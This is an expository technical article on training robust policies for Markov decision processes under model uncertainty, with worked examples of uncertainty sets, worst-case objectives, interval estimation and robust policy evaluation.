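# Training robust policies on adversarial models chosen from an uncertainty set

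## Policies, models and worst-case cost

In automated planning and reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that chooses an agent's action based on what it has observed so far. A *model* describes how the environment responds to those actions, using transition probabilities and costs or rewards. Planning software computes the policy from a model based on measurements, sensors of limited precision or an expert's estimate. The model's probabilities are therefore somewhat wrong, and a policy that is optimal for them can perform far worse in the real environment than the model predicts. One remedy is to train on adversarial models. The designer replaces the single model with a set of plausible ones, computes the current policy's worst-case performance over the set, picks a model on which the policy does badly, retrains it on that model, and repeats.

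Operations researchers have long had this worry. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) described how analysts usually estimate the transition probabilities from historical data, then solve for the optimal policy as if the estimates were exact. That policy is quite sensitive to changes in the probabilities, so ignoring the statistical error can seriously degrade performance.

### Decision processes and policies

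The standard formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T$ and a cost function $C$. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

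A robot has to reach a goal and can take either of two routes. The short route costs 1, but with probability $p$ the robot ends up in a ditch. The long route costs 3 and leads into a ditch with probability $r$. Climbing out of a ditch and finishing the trip costs 10 more. This is an MDP with three states (start, ditch and goal), and the robot's only decision is which route to take at the start.

A policy $\pi$ and a transition function $T$ together determine how likely each possible trip is, and so they determine an expected cost:

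$$J(\pi, T) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} C(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the first time step at which the agent is in a goal state. A trip that never reaches the goal has infinite cost. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, work with this objective, which planners know as the stochastic shortest path problem. Much of the other literature has no goal state and instead sums costs for ever, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the total stays finite. For the robot the sum is short: the expected cost is $1 + 10p$ on the short route and $3 + 10r$ on the long one.

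In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only an observation $O(s)$ of the current state $s$, where the function $O$ maps each state to an element of a finite set $Z$. The agent cannot distinguish two states with the same observation from that observation alone. Noisy sensors, which can produce several readings in one state, fit the same definition after a conversion that enlarges the state space by a polynomial amount. A good policy for a POMDP generally needs memory. For example, a robot that cannot tell two corridors apart from its current observation may still work out where it is from the turns it has already taken. In general, a policy maps the entire history of observations and actions to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

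Histories grow without limit, so a policy needs a more compact representation to be stored on a computer. A *finite-state controller* is a policy with a finite set $N$ of memory nodes. It starts in a node $n_0$. At each step it receives an observation $z$, draws an action from a distribution $\delta(\cdot \mid n, z)$ that depends on the current node $n$ and the observation, and moves to a new node $\eta(n, z)$. Very few nodes can be enough. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) describes a task in which a robot must get past a rock at an unknown position on a grid, which a controller with two nodes solves almost optimally.

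For what follows, the more important advantage of finite-state controllers is that a computer can calculate their expected cost directly, because pairing each environment state with each memory node gives an ordinary Markov chain with $|S| \times |N|$ states. Recurrent neural networks also carry memory and are easier to train, but their worst-case performance is intractable to determine analytically. Galesloot and colleagues point this out, and they train a network and then extract a controller from it.

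### Uncertainty sets and nature

A model with one number for each transition doesn't represent how uncertain that number is. An *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all transition functions that the designer considers possible. For the robot, suppose the designer estimates from terrain surveys that $p$ is in $[0.1, 0.4]$ and $r$ is in $[0.05, 0.1]$. The uncertainty set then contains every model with $p$ and $r$ in these intervals. The *nominal model* is the single best guess, here the midpoints $p = 0.25$ and $r = 0.075$.

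A robust MDP is an MDP with an uncertainty set in place of a single transition function, and a robust POMDP is a POMDP with the same change. The robust POMDP is the general case. Under the definitions in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026), it reduces to a POMDP when the uncertainty set has only one member, to a robust MDP when observations identify every state, and to an MDP when both conditions hold.

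The literature treats the uncertainty as an opponent called *nature*, an imagined second player who selects the model from the uncertainty set that hurts the policy most. Planning for this opponent gives a guarantee, because a policy that performs well on that model will perform at least as well on every other model in the set.

In this game, nature is *static* if it fixes one model for good and *dynamic* if it may choose again at every visit to a state. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, which is the static case. Wind also pushes the drone off course, but with probabilities that change as the wind changes during the flight, which is the dynamic case.

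Memory can improve a policy's worst-case return. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two possible models. In the first, one action leads from the start state to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state with no reward. The agent then returns to the start. In the second model, the two actions are swapped. Without memory, the best worst-case policy is to toss a coin every round. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, observes which state it reaches, and takes the right action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formulas give a guaranteed return of about 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it. The entire gain depends on nature being static, because memory would be useless against an opponent who could swap the actions between rounds.

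In his example, one unknown governs both actions. Many papers instead assume *rectangularity*, meaning that nature chooses the probabilities for each state-action pair independently of the others. The robot's two intervals satisfy this. For rectangular robust MDPs with discounted rewards, Iyengar proved that static and dynamic nature lead to the same value. Bovy and colleagues showed that this equality can fail in robust POMDPs, so choosing between static nature (the dented blade) and dynamic nature (the wind) can change the optimal value there.

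### The robust objective

The *robust value* of a policy is its expected cost under the worst model in the set. The robust objective is to find the policy for which that worst case is least bad:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\; J(\pi, T).$$

The order of min and max matters because the designer commits to a policy first, and nature then picks the model to maximize that policy's cost. Papers often write "inf" and "sup" instead, to cover cases in which no policy or model attains the extreme value. The robot's costs are as follows.

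| Route | Expected cost | Best case | Nominal model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | $1 + 10p$ | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Long | $3 + 10r$ | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |

A planner that uses the nominal model chooses the short route, whose expected cost is 3.5, over the long route, whose expected cost is 3.75. A planner that minimizes the worst-case expected cost chooses the long route, because its worst case is 4 and the short route's is 5. The choices differ because the short route's interval is wider. Its ditch probability could be 0.15 above the midpoint, which adds 1.5 to the expected cost, while the long route's could be only 0.025 above, which adds 0.25. Choosing the route at random doesn't help. If the robot takes the short route with probability $x$, the worst case is $p = 0.4$ and $r = 0.1$, the expected cost is $5x + 4(1-x) = 4 + x$, and the best $x$ is zero. This agrees with a general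 result for discounted rewards, reported in the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), that a robust MDP with convex, rectangular uncertainty sets has an optimal policy that needs neither randomness nor memory.

The long route protects against the worst case: its cost is 1 lower than the short route's if both probabilities are at their highest. But its cost is 0.25 higher under the nominal model and 1.5 higher if both probabilities are at their lowest. The short route has the lower cost whenever $p < r + 0.2$, which holds on about 58 percent of the rectangle of possible pairs. Someone who runs the robot ten thousand times and cares only about the average cost might reasonably choose the short route if they have grounds for thinking the midpoints are about right. The robust objective suits a designer who lacks those grounds, or for whom one bad outcome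 matters more than a slightly worse average.

A policy's robust value is an upper bound on its true expected cost, provided the true model lies in the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément adds that if the procedure that builds the set from data captures the true model with probability 95 percent, the bound holds with at least that probability. The bound applies only to the *expected* cost, so a robot on the long route can still fall into the ditch and incur a cost of 13.

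Some papers maximize reward instead of minimizing cost. With reward equal to minus cost, the objective becomes $\max_\pi \min_{T} \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]$, nature minimizes instead of maximizing, and the two routes have worst-case values of $-5$ and $-4$. The best policy is the same, but every comparison reverses. A low robust value is good for cost but bad for reward, and a safe bound lies above the true cost but below the true reward.

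### From robust dynamic programming to retraining

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern theory dates from the early 2000s, when two groups independently developed *robust dynamic programming*. Ordinary dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the expected value of its successors, while the robust version uses the worst expected value that the uncertainty set allows. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that for suitable sets this requires almost no extra computation, only a factor that grows with the logarithm of the horizon and of the required accuracy. Iyengar proved similar results and made rectangularity central to the theory, borrowing the idea from economists who study ambiguous beliefs. Both groups' journal versions appeared in 2005.

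Robust methods for partially observable problems came later. In *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, Osogami (2015) extended the worst-case recursion to belief states, which are probability distributions over the states the agent might be in. He proved that the robust value function is convex in the belief when the uncertainty set is convex, and used this to build a practical approximation. According to Galesloot and colleagues, the approximation scales poorly to large state spaces. Methods based on convex optimization followed in 2020 and 2021. The better of these handles larger problems, but the user has to fix the size and structure of the controller in advance.

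Robust POMDPs cannot be solved exactly in general. Even for an ordinary POMDP with a goal state, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy achieves a given expected cost, and ordinary POMDPs are a special case of robust ones. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) shows that solving a robust POMDP is equivalent to solving a two-player game with hidden information, for rectangular sets with finitely many corners and goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a hazard. In that setting, whether a policy can guarantee such a goal with at least a given probability is undecidable, although it is decidable with full observation. Practical methods for robust POMDPs therefore aim for a good policy with a trustworthy bound on its worst case, rather than the best policy.

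The method of Galesloot and colleagues, presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, belongs to this practical line. Their *pessimistic iterative planning* joins two things: a linear program that selects a bad model for the current controller, and retraining on the model it selects. In outline, with the robot as illustration, the loop runs like this:

1. **Describe the plausible models.** Write down the uncertainty set, here $p \in [0.1, 0.4]$ and $r \in [0.05, 0.1]$, and train a first policy on some model in it. Trained on the nominal model, the robot takes the short route.
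2. **Evaluate the policy against the whole set.** Compute its robust value, or a safe bound on it. For the short route this is 5, although the nominal model promised 3.5.
3. **Select an adversarial model.** Find a model in the set on which the current policy does badly. For the short route that means $p = 0.4$. The value of $r$ has no effect on a robot that never goes the long way, so suppose the selection returns $r = 0.1$.
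4. **Retrain on that model.** With $p = 0.4$ and $r = 0.1$ the short route costs 5 and the long route 4, so the new policy takes the long route.
5. **Repeat from step 2, keeping the policy with the best robust value so far.** The long route has a robust value of 4 and replaces the short one. Stop when the robust value meets a preset target or the number of rounds reaches its limit.

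## Building the uncertainty set

Building the uncertainty set is the first step of the loop, and it limits what the later steps can achieve. A set that is too small may leave out the real environment, and one that is too large lowers the policy's performance by making it guard against events that never happen. The set's shape also matters, because for some shapes nobody knows an efficient way to find the worst model.

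### Four kinds of set

Designers usually build the set one state-action pair at a time. Let $\hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the nominal distribution over next states and $\mu$ any other distribution over them. Three common rules for which $\mu$ count as plausible are probability intervals, L1 balls and KL balls:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intervals:}\quad & \ell(s') \le \mu(s') \le u(s') \ \text{ for every } s'\\
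\text{L1 ball:}\quad & \sum_{s'} \left|\mu(s') - \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le d\\
\text{KL ball:}\quad & \sum_{s'} \mu(s') \ln \frac{\mu(s')}{\hat T(s' \mid s,a)} \le \kappa
\end{aligned}$$

Intervals bound each probability separately. The L1 and KL balls limit how far the whole distribution can be from the nominal one. The L1 ball measures that distance by adding up the absolute differences between probabilities, and the KL ball uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

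For all three, finding the distribution with the highest expected cost takes little computation. For example, an action might have three possible successors with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and expected remaining costs of 0, 5 and 10, so the nominal expected cost is 3.5. If each probability can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, a sorting procedure described by Suilen and colleagues finds the worst distribution. It first gives every successor its lower bound (0.4, 0.2 and 0.1), which leaves 0.3 to distribute. It then adds this to the successors in order of expected cost, highest first. The third successor gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper bound, and the second gets the remaining 0.1. The worst distribution is therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with an expected cost of 4.5.

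The worst distribution in an L1 ball of radius $d$ is found similarly, by moving probability $d/2$ from the lowest-cost successors to the highest-cost one. With $d = 0.2$, this gives the same answer. For a KL ball, the worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the cost, then rescales. A one-dimensional search finds the growth rate at which the KL divergence equals the radius $\kappa$. With $\kappa \approx 0.0315$, the worst distribution is 0.39, 0.32, 0.29, and the expected cost is again 4.5.

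The most important difference for later sections is the shape of the set. Intervals and L1 balls are polytopes, so a finite number of linear inequalities describes them. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that this description stays small, so a linear program can use the set directly. A KL ball has a curved boundary and needs other methods. It also excludes distributions that give positive probability to a successor whose nominal probability is zero, whereas an L1 ball includes them unless the designer forbids it.

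The fourth kind of set is a finite list of complete models, $\mathcal{T} = \{T_1, \dots, T_n\}$. It suits uncertainty about discrete alternatives, such as which of three corridors is blocked. Evaluating a policy on every model and taking the worst result gives its exact worst case. This method is simple, but the list grows fast when alternatives combine. For example, ten doors that may each be open or shut give 1,024 models.

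### Intervals from data

Suppose the robot from the two-route example has tried the short route 100 times and fallen into the ditch 25 times. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. With $N$ independent trials and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, it gives an interval of half-width

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}},$$

the formula that *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses to learn interval models. For $N = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ it comes to $\sqrt{3.689/200} \approx 0.136$. The interval for $p$ is $0.25 \pm 0.136$, or about $[0.11, 0.39]$, which is roughly the $[0.1, 0.4]$ of the example.

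A model has many probabilities, and the guarantee holds only if every interval contains its true value. If each of 20 intervals has a 5 percent chance of missing, on average one will miss. The usual correction is the union bound, by which the chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the separate chances. Building each of $m$ intervals with error rate $\alpha/m$ therefore keeps the total at $\alpha$. The robot has two unknown probabilities, so $m = 2$, and the half-width for $p$ rises to 0.148. That gives $[0.102, 0.398]$, almost exactly the interval in the example.

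The correction widens the intervals slowly as $m$ grows, because $m$ enters through a logarithm. With 1,000 intervals and 100 trials per state-action pair, the half-width is 0.230, and increasing the trials to about 287 brings it back to 0.136. Some methods also need fewer intervals. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides the error rate only among transitions that are random. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, pool the data from transitions known to share the same probability, so those transitions need only one interval. A state-action pair with no trials gets the interval $[0, 1]$.

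Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials than necessary for rare events, because it ignores that frequencies near 0 or 1 fluctuate less. Establishing the long route's interval of $[0.05, 0.1]$ this way would take almost 3,000 trials. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead, and for 25 falls in 100 trials it gives about $[0.17, 0.35]$. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) combined better statistical methods like this one with knowledge of the model's structure. They needed up to a hundred times fewer samples for the same precision, with almost no extra computing time. They also warn that L1 balls estimated from data scale poorly with the number of successors.

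### Rectangularity and why it helps

The rectangularity of the two-route example is called *(s,a)-rectangularity* in full. It means that the whole set is the product of the sets $\mathcal{T}(s,a)$ for the single state-action pairs:

$$\mathcal{T} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{T}(s,a).$$

A weaker condition is *s-rectangularity*, $\mathcal{T} = \prod_s \mathcal{T}_s$, which lets the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but not on those in other states. The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle is the set of points whose two coordinates can vary independently, each within its own range.

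Independence makes the worst case easy to compute. Grand-Clément explains why for a fixed memoryless policy. In each state, nature picks a distribution from that state's set, much as an agent picks an action. Since any combination of picks is allowed, nature faces an ordinary MDP, which dynamic programming solves one state at a time. For (s,a)-rectangular polytopes and discounted rewards, Pérez proves that computing the robust value of a fixed deterministic memoryless policy takes polynomial time.

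Without rectangularity the same task is NP-hard, even for convex sets, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Grand-Clément adapts a proof from earlier work that starts with a classic NP-hard question, whether a network of $n$ nodes has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. Each node becomes a state with a single action, the probabilities along the links are uncertain, and every visit to the starting node gives a reward of 1. The difficulty comes from an added constraint that ties the states together by requiring the probabilities leading *into* each node to sum to 1 as well.

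Nature minimizes the discounted return by keeping the agent away from the start for as long as possible. The added constraint caps the average time to get back to the start at $n$ steps, so the discounted return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It equals this bound only if every trip back takes exactly $n$ steps, which requires a round trip through all the nodes. Computing the worst case would therefore determine whether the network has such a round trip. In general, even approximating the robust cost is NP-hard, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026).

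### Combinations that cannot occur

A rectangular set can be too conservative when one hidden cause moves many probabilities together. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction, and a delay on either leg carries a penalty of 10. A headwind on the way out is a tailwind on the way back. Let the chance of a delay be $q$ on the outward leg and $0.5 - q$ on the return leg, with $q$ in $[0.1, 0.4]$. The expected total penalty is then 5 for every $q$. A rectangular set keeps the interval $[0.1, 0.4]$ for each leg but drops the link between them, so the adversary can set both probabilities to 0.4 and the robust value becomes 8. This worst-case model cannot occur, because a steady wind cannot be a headwind on both legs.

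Dependence within a single state can also change which policy is best. Suppose the robot's two ditch probabilities move in opposite directions, with $p = 0.1 + 0.3w$ and $r = 0.1 - 0.05w$ for an unknown $w$ between 0 and 1. The short route then costs $2 + 3w$ and the long route $4 - 0.5w$. A robot that takes the short route with probability $1/7$ has an expected cost of $26/7 \approx 3.71$ for every $w$, which is lower than the worst-case cost of 4 from always taking the long route. Randomizing did not help under the rectangular set. The gain here depends on nature fixing $w$ before it sees which route the robot has chosen. Suilen and colleagues note that papers on s-rectangular sets often leave this assumption implicit.

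Links of this kind are common. In the Mars rover example of Schnitzer and colleagues, a controller communicates with the rover over two unreliable satellite channels. A message gets through with probability $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known and depend on the rover's position, and the channel reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are unknown. Their method turns every interval estimated from data into a constraint on $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Suppose one position uses only the first channel and its data give $\theta_1$ in $[0.8, 0.9]$, while another position weights the channels equally and its data give a success probability in $[0.6, 0.7]$. Then $\theta_2$ must lie in $[0.3, 0.6]$. This also bounds the success probability at any position that uses only the second channel, even if the rover has never been there. With a separate interval for each position,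 the bound for an unvisited position would be $[0, 1]$.

The tighter set is no longer rectangular, so computing the worst case is again NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose the tighter set in somewhat larger sets over which the worst case is easier to compute. The bound stays valid because the larger sets contain every model in the tighter one, and in the paper's benchmarks the uncertainty was still substantially smaller than with separate intervals.

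### Width and conservatism

The long route has a worst-case cost of 4, so the short route is robustly better only if $1 + 10p$ is below 4 at the top of the interval, which requires an upper bound on $p$ below 0.3. After 100 trials the upper bound is 0.386, so the robot takes the long route. If the observed frequency stays at 0.25, Hoeffding's half-width falls to 0.05 after 738 trials, and any further trials make the short route the better choice, even though the terrain has not changed.

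The choice of statistical method can also change the decision. With 100 falls in 400 trials, Hoeffding's upper bound on the fall probability is 0.318, which makes the short route's worst case 4.18. Clopper–Pearson gives a bound of 0.295 and a worst case of 3.95. The robot would choose different routes from the same data, so it is worth using the tighter interval before debating whether robust planning is too cautious.

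Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, call worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary, and they optimize the average over the set instead. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, object more specifically to treating state-action pairs as independent, which lets the environment change completely at every step. Their objection is strongest under partial observability. With full observation and discounted rewards, Iyengar's result shows that the worst case is the same whether the environment stays fixed or changes at every step, so the excess caution comes from the impossible combinations that independence allows.

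One reply is to make the set smaller. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) argues that a set containing the true model with 95 percent probability is larger than a 95 percent guarantee requires. Such a set gives valid bounds for every policy and every assignment of values to states, but the designer needs a valid bound only for the policy that the planner returns. For example, if the robot takes the long route, an interval for $p$ that misses the true value does no harm. The paper constructs smaller sets that keep the guarantee in a Bayesian setting, where the designer starts from a prior distribution over models. If the designer instead cuts the radius until the policy looks reasonable, the stated probability no longer applies.

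A second reply changes the objective. The percentile criterion asks for the policy with the lowest cost level $y$ that holds with a chosen probability:

$$\min_{\pi,\, y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left[J(\pi, T) \le y\right] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability is over the designer's beliefs about $T$. If those beliefs spread $p$ and $r$ evenly over their intervals, then at $\delta = 0.05$ the short route has a level of 4.85 and the long route 3.98. The long route still wins, and the short one overtakes it only when the designer accepts a confidence below 60 percent. So a quantile objective does not necessarily give a bolder policy. It is also NP-hard to optimize, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes, and that paper approximates it with rectangular sets. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the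 usual Bayesian sets can give a suboptimal policy for this purpose.

The third reply is to model the dependence, as in the rover example. Researchers have looked for sets that link states and still allow dynamic programming. The best known are *r-rectangular* sets, in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of $r$ unknown ones. Grand-Clément proves that if rewards don't depend on the next state, every memoryless policy has the same robust value under an r-rectangular set as under the (s,a)-rectangular set obtained by dropping the links. If rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even for $r = 1$. When the structure is known, relaxations like those of Schnitzer and colleagues seem better, because they remove impossible models and keep the guarantee.

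### Models outside the set and zero lower bounds

The guarantee fails if the true model lies outside the set. If the long route's real ditch probability is 0.2, its expected cost is 5, which exceeds the robust value's bound of 4. This can happen because of unlucky samples, which the error rate $\alpha$ accounts for, or, more troublingly, because the data came from the wrong conditions. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent trials with an unchanging probability. If the robot made all its trials in a dry summer, more of them only narrow the interval around the summer value, and the true probability in winter may be well outside it. No confidence level accounts for this change, so the designer has to widen the set by judgment or collect new data.

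Intervals that include zero cause a different problem. Suppose a robot in the ditch tries repeatedly to climb out, each attempt costs 1, and the chance of success is somewhere in $[0, 0.5]$. Nature picks 0, so the robot never reaches the goal and the expected cost is infinite. Both routes carry some risk of the ditch, so both have an infinite robust value and the planner can't use that value to choose between them. Galesloot and colleagues therefore require every possible transition in pessimistic iterative planning to have a lower bound above zero. This condition is called *graph preservation* because it ensures that every model in the set has the same possible transitions. When costs are discounted, the total stays finite without it.

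When data produce a lower bound of zero, a common remedy is to replace it with a small number $\varepsilon$. Schnitzer and colleagues describe this as an option when the designer already knows which transitions can happen. The choice of $\varepsilon$ still matters, because the robot needs $1/\varepsilon$ attempts on average in the worst case, which is 100 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. It is better to get the bound from data where possible. After 2 successes in 100 attempts, Hoeffding's lower bound is below zero, but the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.0024. The Clopper–Pearson bound is positive as soon as the robot has climbed out once.

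## Evaluating a policy against the whole set

The second step of the loop computes how badly the current policy could do anywhere in the uncertainty set. This is easy for the two-route robot, because the short route's cost of $1 + 10p$ is highest at the top of the interval for $p$. In a longer task, the worst value of one probability depends on the costs of its successors, which depend on the worst values of other probabilities. Trying every combination of interval endpoints quickly becomes infeasible, since 40 independent intervals already have about a trillion combinations. *Robust policy evaluation* avoids this by computing the worst case one step at a time.

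### The robust Markov chain

For a single transition function $T$, the pairs $\langle s, n\rangle$ of environment state and memory node form an ordinary Markov chain. With $\delta(a \mid n, O(s))$ as the controller's probability of taking action $a$ and $n' = \eta(n, O(s))$ as its next node, the chain has these probabilities and costs:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\langle s', n'\rangle \mid \langle s, n\rangle) &= \sum_{a} \delta(a \mid n, O(s))\; T(s' \mid s, a)\\
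C(\langle s, n\rangle) &= \sum_{a} \delta(a \mid n, O(s))\; C(s, a)
\end{aligned}$$

Galesloot and colleagues replace $T$ with the uncertainty set, which gives a *robust Markov chain*. The controller fixes the agent's behaviour in this chain, so only nature still has choices to make.

Suppose the robot is in the ditch and can try to reverse out or drive forwards. Each attempt costs 1. Reversing works with a probability in $[0.2, 0.5]$ and driving forwards with a probability in $[0.5, 0.8]$. The camera shows the same mud after every failure, so a controller that alternates between the two needs two memory nodes, one for "reverse next" and one for "forwards next". The chain has one state for the ditch paired with each node, and one for the goal. Always driving forwards would be a better plan, with a worst-case cost of 2, but alternating is enough to show the calculation.

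### The robust Bellman equation

Let $V(\langle s,n\rangle)$ be the worst-case expected cost of getting from the pair $\langle s,n\rangle$ to the goal. It is zero at the goal, and everywhere else it satisfies the robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$V(\langle s,n\rangle) = \sum_{a} \delta(a \mid n, O(s)) \left[ C(s,a) + \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{T}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, V(\langle s', n'\rangle) \right].$$

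The equation adds the cost of the next action to the worst expected cost of what follows. Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, the maximum can be taken separately for each action. The policy's robust value is the average of $V(\langle s, n_0\rangle)$ over the possible starting states $s$, with the memory in its initial node $n_0$.

Since $V$ appears on both sides, the usual method is to start with $V = 0$ everywhere, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the new $V$, and repeat. In the ditch, nature always picks the lowest chance of success, so the two equations are

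$$V_{\text{reverse}} = 1 + 0.8\,V_{\text{forwards}}, \qquad V_{\text{forwards}} = 1 + 0.5\,V_{\text{reverse}}.$$

| Round | Ditch, reverse next | Ditch, forwards next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.52 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 2.26 |
| Limit | 3 | 2.5 |

After $k$ rounds, the table holds the worst-case cost of the first $k$ attempts. Its limit is the *fixed point*, the table of values that another round leaves unchanged. A controller that begins by reversing has a robust value of 3.

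### Finding the worst distribution

Each round requires solving the inner maximization for every pair and action. For probability intervals, the sorting procedure from the previous section does this greedily, assigning probability to the highest-cost successors first.

Take three successors with intervals $[0.1, 0.5]$, $[0.2, 0.6]$ and $[0.1, 0.4]$ and current costs of 10, 4 and 1. The lower bounds use up 0.4, which leaves 0.6. The successor that costs 10 takes 0.4 of this and reaches its upper bound of 0.5. The one that costs 4 takes the other 0.2, and the cheapest stays at 0.1. The worst distribution is 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, and its expected cost is

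$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 6.7.$$

No other distribution in the intervals has a higher expected cost, because any alternative would have to move some probability from a higher-cost successor to a lower-cost one. Moving an amount $\epsilon$ lowers the expected cost by $\epsilon$ times the difference between their costs. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper, mentions a bisection method due to Nilim and El Ghaoui that solves the same problem. For intervals, it amounts to searching for the threshold cost above which successors get their upper bounds and below which they get their lower bounds. In the example, that threshold is 4.

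The costs in this calculation are the current values of $V$, so the order of the successors can change from round to round. The order can also differ between memory nodes, because the controller's later actions depend on its memory. If the same three successors cost 1, 4 and 10 after a different node, the greedy rule assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the expected cost is 6.1. Nature then uses different distributions at the two nodes for the same action in the same state.

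### Convergence and stopping

With discounted costs, the iteration always converges. Grand-Clément shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is a thousand times smaller after at most 66 rounds. Without discounting, convergence depends on the controller, which Galesloot and colleagues require to reach the goal with probability one. The right-hand side of the equation is then a contraction in a weighted maximum norm, meaning that the largest error, after dividing each pair's error by a suitable positive weight, shrinks by at least a fixed factor every round. The weights are necessary because the error of a pair several steps from the goal can be as large as that of its successors.

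A controller that drives in circles forever fails this condition. Its expected cost is infinite, so its values grow with every round. A program can check the condition before iterating. In a finite chain, the controller reaches the goal with probability one exactly when a path to the goal exists from every pair it can reach. Under graph preservation, every model has the same possible transitions, so one check covers the whole set.

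Deciding when to stop the iteration is harder. Stopping once a round changes the values by less than some tolerance doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose each attempt to leave the ditch costs 1 and succeeds with a probability of at least 0.001, so that the robust value is 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.01, the iteration stops after about 4,600 rounds at a value of 990, so the error is a thousand times the tolerance. The result is also not a safe upper bound, because an iteration that starts from zero approaches the robust value from below.

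Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) write in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* that two tools for interval models, PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl, use unsound stopping rules and give no guarantee on the result. Galesloot and colleagues ran their evaluations in PRISM, so their published robust values have no guaranteed precision, although their theorems about the exact fixed point still hold.

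One remedy is to test a candidate bound directly. If one round of the iteration raises none of the candidate values, further rounds can only lower them towards the fixed point, so the candidate is a valid upper bound. In the slow ditch, 990 fails because the next round gives 990.01, while 1,001 passes because the next round gives 1,000.999. Meggendorfer and colleagues developed algorithms that provide precision guarantees at any point in the computation. For stochastic shortest paths, they assume that each action's possible successors are known and only the probabilities are uncertain, as graph preservation ensures. Their prototype solved robust MDPs with a million states in under a minute. Evaluating a controller is a special case of that problem in which the agent has only one action in each state.

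Another approach is *policy iteration* on nature's side. The program picks a model, solves a system of linear equations for its exact costs, switches nature to the worst distribution for those costs, and repeats until no switch raises them. In the alternating example, the interval midpoints give costs of about 2.14 and 1.75. Nature then switches to success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, which give costs of 3 and 2.5, and no further switch raises them. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this method to evaluate fixed policies. The method needs few rounds in practice, but solving the equations for a large chain takes longer than one pass of the iteration.

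### A safe bound that can be too high

Galesloot and colleagues prove that the fixed point is a conservative upper bound on the controller's worst-case cost. The calculation treats every pair $\langle s,n\rangle$ separately, so nature can choose a different distribution for each memory node. A model in the uncertainty set has only one distribution for each state and action, regardless of the memory node. Nature therefore has at least as many options in the robust Markov chain as in the original problem, so the maximum cost it can cause is at least as high.

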